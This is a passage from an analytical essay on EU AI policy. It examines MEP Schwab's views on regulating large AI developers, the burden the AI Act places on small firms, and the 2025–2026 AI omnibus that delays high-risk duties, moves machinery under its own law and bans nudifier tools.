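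The preliminary findings came only in June 2026, almost a year and a half after Schwab's call in Brussels, and the duties take effect even later. This is hardly the immediate action he had urged, and the best AI models of January 2025 are long out of date, though an ordinary competition case could well have taken longer.

The DMA puts the burden on gatekeepers, as Schwab wants, and imposes no compliance costs on other companies. The Commission's review lists small firms that have already gained from the law. More than 40 companies, most of them SMEs, have built services on data that users can now transfer, and new app stores and messaging services have opened. But the Commission is assessing its own law, and it admits that SMEs are often unaware of the opportunities. Most of its examples also come from outside AI.

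A more open market does not necessarily favour European companies either. Google's rivals on Android include OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was already the leading chatbot when Schwab spoke in January 2025. A French or German assistant will get the same access as ChatGPT in July 2027, but ChatGPT has far more users who might benefit from it.

### Enforcing EU rules abroad

Schwab worries that strict rules will put European companies at a disadvantage unless foreign companies follow them too. Inside the EU this is less of a problem, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells there. But an American developer can launch at home first and deal with European law later, while a European start-up usually has to comply from its first sale.

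His first remedy is the Brussels Effect, the tendency of global companies to adopt EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, also believes in it. In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei credits the EU's data-protection law with better privacy for people outside Europe. He also mentions food companies that put fewer additives and colourings in the products they sell in Europe, but this example shows the effect's limits, since those companies kept making the other version for customers elsewhere.

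AI developers can do the same, or delay a European launch. Techzine noted in March 2024 that Google's chatbots tended to arrive late in Europe. Such delays might give European competitors more time, but they also leave European businesses with older tools.

The second remedy, Europe's position in the chip supply chain, is the article's weakest idea for enforcing rules on AI models. Schwab mentions it without explaining how he would use it. Europe's main strength there is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Using ASML to enforce the AI Act would be difficult because the Dutch government decides on its export licences. Withholding machines would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan or South Korea well before it hurt an American developer that had ignored a request from Brussels.

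### Investment

Schwab's main figure is that private investment in AI is seven times higher in the United States than in Europe. It comes from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Schwab uses it to argue for more investment rather than lighter regulation. The AI Act cannot explain much of the gap, because it entered into force only a month before Draghi's report came out. Binding rules on American developers will not close the gap either.

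He would spend the money on specialised tools and on people. He thinks schools and universities should teach technical AI skills, workers should have opportunities to retrain, and Europe should give its experts reasons to stay. He also wants research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he worries that developers do not understand their own systems.

Schwab supports a "CERN for AI" to coordinate the investment. The proposal comes from the EPP's 2024 manifesto and is named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. It could give SMEs, universities and civil society access to resources they cannot afford alone, and could cooperate with countries outside the EU that comply strictly with its rules. Schwab names no budget and does not say whether the laboratory would train large general-purpose models. Training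 them would mean building the kind of system he considers most dangerous, though under public control. If the laboratory built only specialised tools, European companies would still depend on American or Chinese general-purpose models for everything else.

### The case from start-ups, and Benifei's reply

Many start-ups never accepted that the Act would spare them. The German AI Association summarised a survey of 113 EU-based AI start-ups and some venture capital firms. The summary is undated but predates the Act's adoption, since it still treats introducing the Act as a choice.

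Between 33% and 50% of the start-ups' AI systems would have counted as high-risk, far above the 5–15% in the Commission's impact assessment. Half of the start-ups believed the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. Most of the venture capital firms (73%) expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. Investors also expected to move money towards low-risk applications, companies outside AI and, to some extent, companies outside Europe. The association argued that exemptions for SMEs would not help much, because a start-up that hopes to grow has to prepare for the full rules from the beginning.

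The survey collected expectations about a draft from people with an interest in softening it. The summary omits how the organisers chose the start-ups and how many investors took part, so the 73% could represent very few firms. The wide range for high-risk systems suggests many founders could not tell which category they belonged to. The final Act also exempts some systems in sensitive areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The survey is decent evidence that founders and investors were worried in advance, but it cannot show how many have since left or stopped.

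Benifei considers the complaint too easy. He writes that people look at two or three very successful companies in an unregulated market and overlook the accidents, the lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and the European welfare applicants and students harmed by bad algorithms. He thinks people will adopt AI widely only if they trust it as they trust an appliance with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules. He also points out that a start-up has one rulebook for the whole EU, while American states are each writing their own. Small firms also get preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, where they do not risk penalties.

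The single rulebook is a real advantage, and it was Schwab's first point in the June 2023 debate. The trust argument is plausible, but Benifei offers no evidence that customers prefer AI products because of the Act. Sandboxes help with testing, but a firm still has to meet the full requirements once it sells the product.

### Mistral and Microsoft

Some of the Act's supporters had the opposite worry, that lawmakers would be too generous to European companies. In 2023 France resisted binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect Mistral AI, which had lobbied for voluntary rules. Early in 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in return for shares. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who had wanted testing duties for more models, said angrily that the Act had almost collapsed "under the guise of no rules for 'European champions'" and that Mistral had played the regulators.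 Techzine reported that Benifei and his co-rapporteur Tudorache, asked about it at a press conference, said that what companies did with the legislation was up to them.

At Mistral's estimated value of €2 billion, the €15 million investment would buy less than 1% of the company, too little to control it. But the episode showed that a European champion may still need an American partner for money, computing power and customers, so an exemption meant to strengthen Europe can also benefit that partner.

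This objection applies more strongly to the French position of 2023 than to Schwab's. He supports a threshold based on computing power, whatever the developer's nationality, and Mistral's largest models appear to be above it. But his language is less precise than the rule, because he contrasts big companies "often based outside the EU" with "smaller European AI companies", as if size and nationality were linked.

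### High-risk duties for small firms

Schwab's assurance that SMEs are spared concerns the rules for general-purpose models. Few small firms train such models, and fewer still could afford one above the compute threshold, so the assurance is mostly sound as far as it goes. But the Act's high-risk duties depend on what a product is for, and a firm with ten employees can sell a high-risk product. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, four small firms would have faced very different requirements:

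| The firm's product | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Customer-service chatbot, using another company's model | Tell users that they are talking to a machine |
| Software that ranks job applicants, using the same model | Full high-risk duties |
| Software that finds tumours in medical scans, trained by the firm itself | Full high-risk duties if medical-device law requires an outside check |
| Software that predicts when a factory machine will fail | Usually no new duties |

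The third product is Schwab's leading example of safe, specialised AI, yet the Act may require far more of its maker than of a firm that builds a chatbot on GPT. He knew about this problem in 2022, when he tried to stop the Act from applying directly to medical devices, but his later article does not mention it.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the burden. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Companies generally supported the Act's risk-based approach but struggled to classify their products and complained of repetitive documentation and high costs. The researchers found that the burden fell disproportionately on SMEs. They also recorded companies avoiding AI or high-risk products, sceptical investors, and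 "calculated non-compliance", where a firm decides that breaking the rules is worth the risk. However, compliance also came up as a competitive advantage, which gives Benifei some support.

Fifteen interviews can show how a burden arises, but not how many firms bear it or how much they pay. The German AI Association supported the study, though civil society groups that defend the Act also took part. Most of the high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so companies were describing preparations and fears more than experience. The omnibus, which the Council approved in June 2026 according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), has since postponed those duties, and good figures on their actual cost will not be available for some time.

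In the study, Hacker and colleagues recommend relying more on sectoral laws for high-risk products, which is close to what Schwab wanted in 2022. They would do this by moving from the approach in the first part of the Act's product annex to the approach in the second. This would probably help a small medical-software company more than any rule aimed at OpenAI.

### Do duties on model makers help their customers?

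Schwab could answer that strict rules for model makers also help the small firms that build on their models. The German AI Association (2023) is a useful source on this because its members include both groups. In a statement of 30 November 2023, it opposed sorting models by computing power, which it called impractical and inflexible, and wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk applications. But it also asked for a clear list of minimum duties for model developers. Much like Parliament's negotiators, it argued that without good documentation, the firms that use a model, many of them SMEs, carry a legal risk they cannot manage.

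The final Act requires model makers to provide documentation, which should help a start-up that sells hiring software find out what its underlying model can do and where it fails. The start-up must still meet all the high-risk duties for its own product. The documentation duty applies well below the threshold that Schwab emphasises, while the extra duties above that threshold mainly address large-scale dangers. The start-up gains some security from those extra duties, but it cannot use them to check whether its software treats older applicants fairly. To relieve small customers, the EU would have to enforce the ordinary duties on all model makers at least as firmly as the strict duties on a few.

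Two years after the association's statement, Hacker and colleagues still found unclear responsibilities between model makers and their customers, and complaints that liability was being passed along the chain. They recommend clearer rules for firms that fine-tune, or further train, somebody else's model for their own purpose.

The uncertainty also affects competition. The association warned in 2023 that the richest developers could offer to cover any legal costs their customers faced because of a model's output. A small European developer could not match that offer, so a cautious customer would choose the American model even if the European one was just as good.

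## The 2025–2026 revision of the AI Act

Companies were asking for a pause in the AI Act by mid-2025, before most of its duties applied. By mid-2026, the EU had passed the AI omnibus, which delays the high-risk rules and simplifies some others. Schwab supported simplification throughout, though mostly in general terms.

### Schwab on simplification

He spoke about the plan in Parliament on 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed it, in a debate on a wider package of changes to EU digital law. He said that European companies had to be able to compete worldwide and, like all other companies, had to respect EU rules. But he said those rules came from different periods and did not fit together well. "We want our rules to be respected, but we want rules that are coherent", he said, according to a collection of plenary speeches published by a small German party, Partei des Fortschritts.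 He said he had just visited a start-up in the Black Forest, in his constituency, whose staff knew how to reconcile AI with data protection but needed coherent rules to do it.

When a colleague questioned him, Schwab said he did not want to "break anything down". He wanted the rules on AI and digital services to match the EU's data-protection law, which was then about ten years old. He welcomed the package but mentioned neither the delay to the high-risk rules nor the duties on the largest models.

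His earlier speeches give a better idea of what he means by simplification. In October 2024 he described a firm in his constituency that had 1,600 reporting obligations because it supplied a larger company. He suggested that its owner should instead sign a sheet of paper confirming he had read and understood the rules. In March 2025, in a debate on the first of the Commission's omnibus laws, he argued that companies should still have to comply, but without reporting on it in detail every year. In September he dismissed the charge of deregulation as a fairy tale.

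Schwab was not talking about AI in those three speeches, and the idea would be hard to apply to it. Much of the high-risk regime consists of documentation requirements, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a company trained its hiring software on sound data. If the authorities had only a signature, they would often learn of a problem after it had harmed someone.

Meanwhile, Schwab was asking for more regulation of the biggest companies. On 8 October 2025 he told the Commission to bring cloud computing and AI under the Digital Markets Act before the end of the year. Twelve days later, speaking for the EPP Group, he welcomed a fine on Google but complained that it had taken four years, and he urged the EU to deal with AI bots sooner.

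Schwab voted for Parliament's negotiating position on the omnibus on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's roll call. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* reports that in the final vote on 16 June, 167 EPP members voted in favour, none voted against, one abstained and 16 did not vote. These group totals do not show how Schwab himself voted.

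### From the calls for a pause to the new law

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, whose report Schwab had used to argue for more investment, called for a pause of only the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. Draghi's proposal was much closer to Schwab's argument than the companies' was, because it kept the duties on the largest models.

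Governments had also taken up the subject. Poland made simplifying digital rules a priority in June 2025, when it held the Council presidency, according to a briefing by Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). In Germany, Schwab's party, the CDU, had returned to power under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, so it now set the national government's line, which it had not done in 2023. On the eve of the Commission's proposal, Merz's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, hoped for "a big bold step in the right direction", according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

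The Commission published the proposal on 19 November. It blamed the delay on member states that had not put the Act into effect and on companies' need for time to adapt, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Technical standards were also late. Standards turn a broad duty, such as using sound data, into steps an engineer can follow, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission therefore wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but mean that the duties could start before the standards are ready.

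Arba Kokalari of the EPP, one of the two Swedes who had voted against the committees' text in 2023, was Parliament's co-rapporteur for IMCO. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said that companies needed to know whether they were high-risk, and that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal and her counterpart from the civil liberties committee, stressed that the compromise was acceptable to at least the centrist parties. The full Parliament backed it by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

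The hardest question in the talks with the Council, which Schwab had raised in 2022, was how the AI Act should apply to products that already had their own safety laws. Parliament wanted lighter obligations under the Act for these products, which include medical devices, radio equipment and toys. Axel Voss, now the EPP's shadow rapporteur, and the liberal Svenja Hahn defended the plan on 22 April. *Simplifying AI without reducing protection* (Hahn and Voss, 2026) denied that the plan was an attack on consumers or workers, and argued that layers of regulation were weakening Europe against its competitors. The talks stalled a few days later, and the Greens blamed the EPP.

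Delay was risky for everyone, because the original high-risk rules would start on 2 August if the amendment was not in force by then. On 7 May, the negotiators reached a deal that loosened and postponed duties for industry and added a ban on sexualised deepfake tools (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Of those abstentions, 135 came from the three groups to the right of the EPP, almost all of whose members had supported the March text. Most Social Democrats and Greens voted in favour both times. The totals do not show why members abstained, and French members of several groups abstained together, so national politics may have played a part. But the pattern is what one would expect if the Council had moved the text towards the centre. The Council adopted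 the law on 29 June, about a month before the deadline.

### What changed

| Subject | The Act as adopted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Duties come through machinery law; the Commission has until August 2028 to write them |
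| Relief for smaller companies | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| "Nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates, same compute threshold |

The 16-month delay for high-risk uses will have effects long after 2027. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements for it, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them all.

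Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. They may now use simpler documentation, and they face lower maximum fines. The maximum for most breaches of the high-risk rules is ordinarily €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs, and now for small mid-caps, the lower figure applies. For a company with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million, this change cuts the maximum fine from €15 million to €3.6 million.

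The revision changes which law applies to machinery. The Commission had proposed amending only the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation law, but the final act also amends the Machinery Regulation, according to the act's full name in the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). Machinery has in effect moved from Part A of the AI Act's product annex to Part B, the move Schwab had sought for medical devices.

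The ban on nudifiers, tools that produce fake nude images of real people, followed a scandal in January 2026 over Grok. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. The ban had little to do with simplification, but McNamara thought citizens expected it.

The omnibus changed little for developers of general-purpose models. CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, had complained that the proposal failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic-risk models, and the final law did not raise it either. Providers of image and text generators already on the market got a few extra months before they had to mark their output as artificial. The omnibus also extends the AI Office's supervision to systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that made the model, except in areas such as law enforcement,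 which national authorities still oversee.

### The critics

Stan (2026) reported in July, in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, that industry found the deregulation drive too slow and digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Each side had a reasonable case, but they were often talking about different parts of the package.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. This criticism is fair for software used in hiring or credit, whose makers will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. It is less fair for machinery, where the change is permanent, and it doesn't account for the systems that reach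 the market early enough to avoid the requirements.

For trade unions, the machinery change is the main problem. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI system is supposed to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the forklift does not brake. The driver gets no warning, and nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's high-risk rules require such records, but the Act will not require machinery makers to keep them until the Commission has written equivalent requirements into machinery law. Until then, makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

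The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has some requirements of its own for safety functions that rely on machine learning. Makers of other high-risk products also have until August 2028, so workers lose little time if the Commission meets its deadline. The unions have more reason to worry about what the Commission will write and about a narrower definition of "safety component", which could take AI-assisted braking out of the high-risk category.

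In November 2025, Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the Commission's proposal amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". He was referring to the whole digital package, which also included a separate plan to loosen data-protection law and make it easier to train AI on personal data. His criticism is more persuasive for that plan than for the AI Act, where the changes Big Tech wanted most did not happen.

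### How the omnibus compares with Schwab's argument

Schwab's article appeared ten months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, so any comparison between the two is an inference from the article, not his own assessment of the law.

The treatment of general-purpose models fits Schwab's argument best. The EU postponed rules for makers of hiring software and medical devices but let the AI Office's powers over the largest developers begin on time, although Mistral and other European companies had asked for a pause there too. Putting a developer's model and chatbot under the same supervisor also fits a policy of focusing on a few large firms.

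Relief for small mid-caps also fits Schwab's views, though it slightly disadvantages the smallest companies. A start-up with 20 employees no longer has lighter paperwork and lower maximum fines than a competitor with 600. But both are still tiny compared with Google, and a growing start-up no longer faces the full rules as soon as it stops being an SME. The German AI Association had complained about this problem.

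The high-risk rules are delayed by 16 months for companies of every size, though small firms probably need the time more because they have fewer lawyers and depend more on finished standards. The exemption for systems already on the market favours companies with a product to sell before December 2027, and these will often be established ones. Start-ups founded later will have to compete with them while meeting requirements that the older products are exempt from, which is close to the opposite of what Schwab wanted.

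Moving machinery to its own law follows the reasoning of Schwab's 2022 amendments and, like them, helps both large and small companies. But the final law moved only machinery, leaving out medical devices, the sector he had tried to exempt. Parliament's March position, which he voted for, would have eased the rules for medical devices too. A small company that makes software for finding tumours gets an extra year to prepare, but no exemption. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed moving medical devices to Part B in a separate reform of medical-device law.
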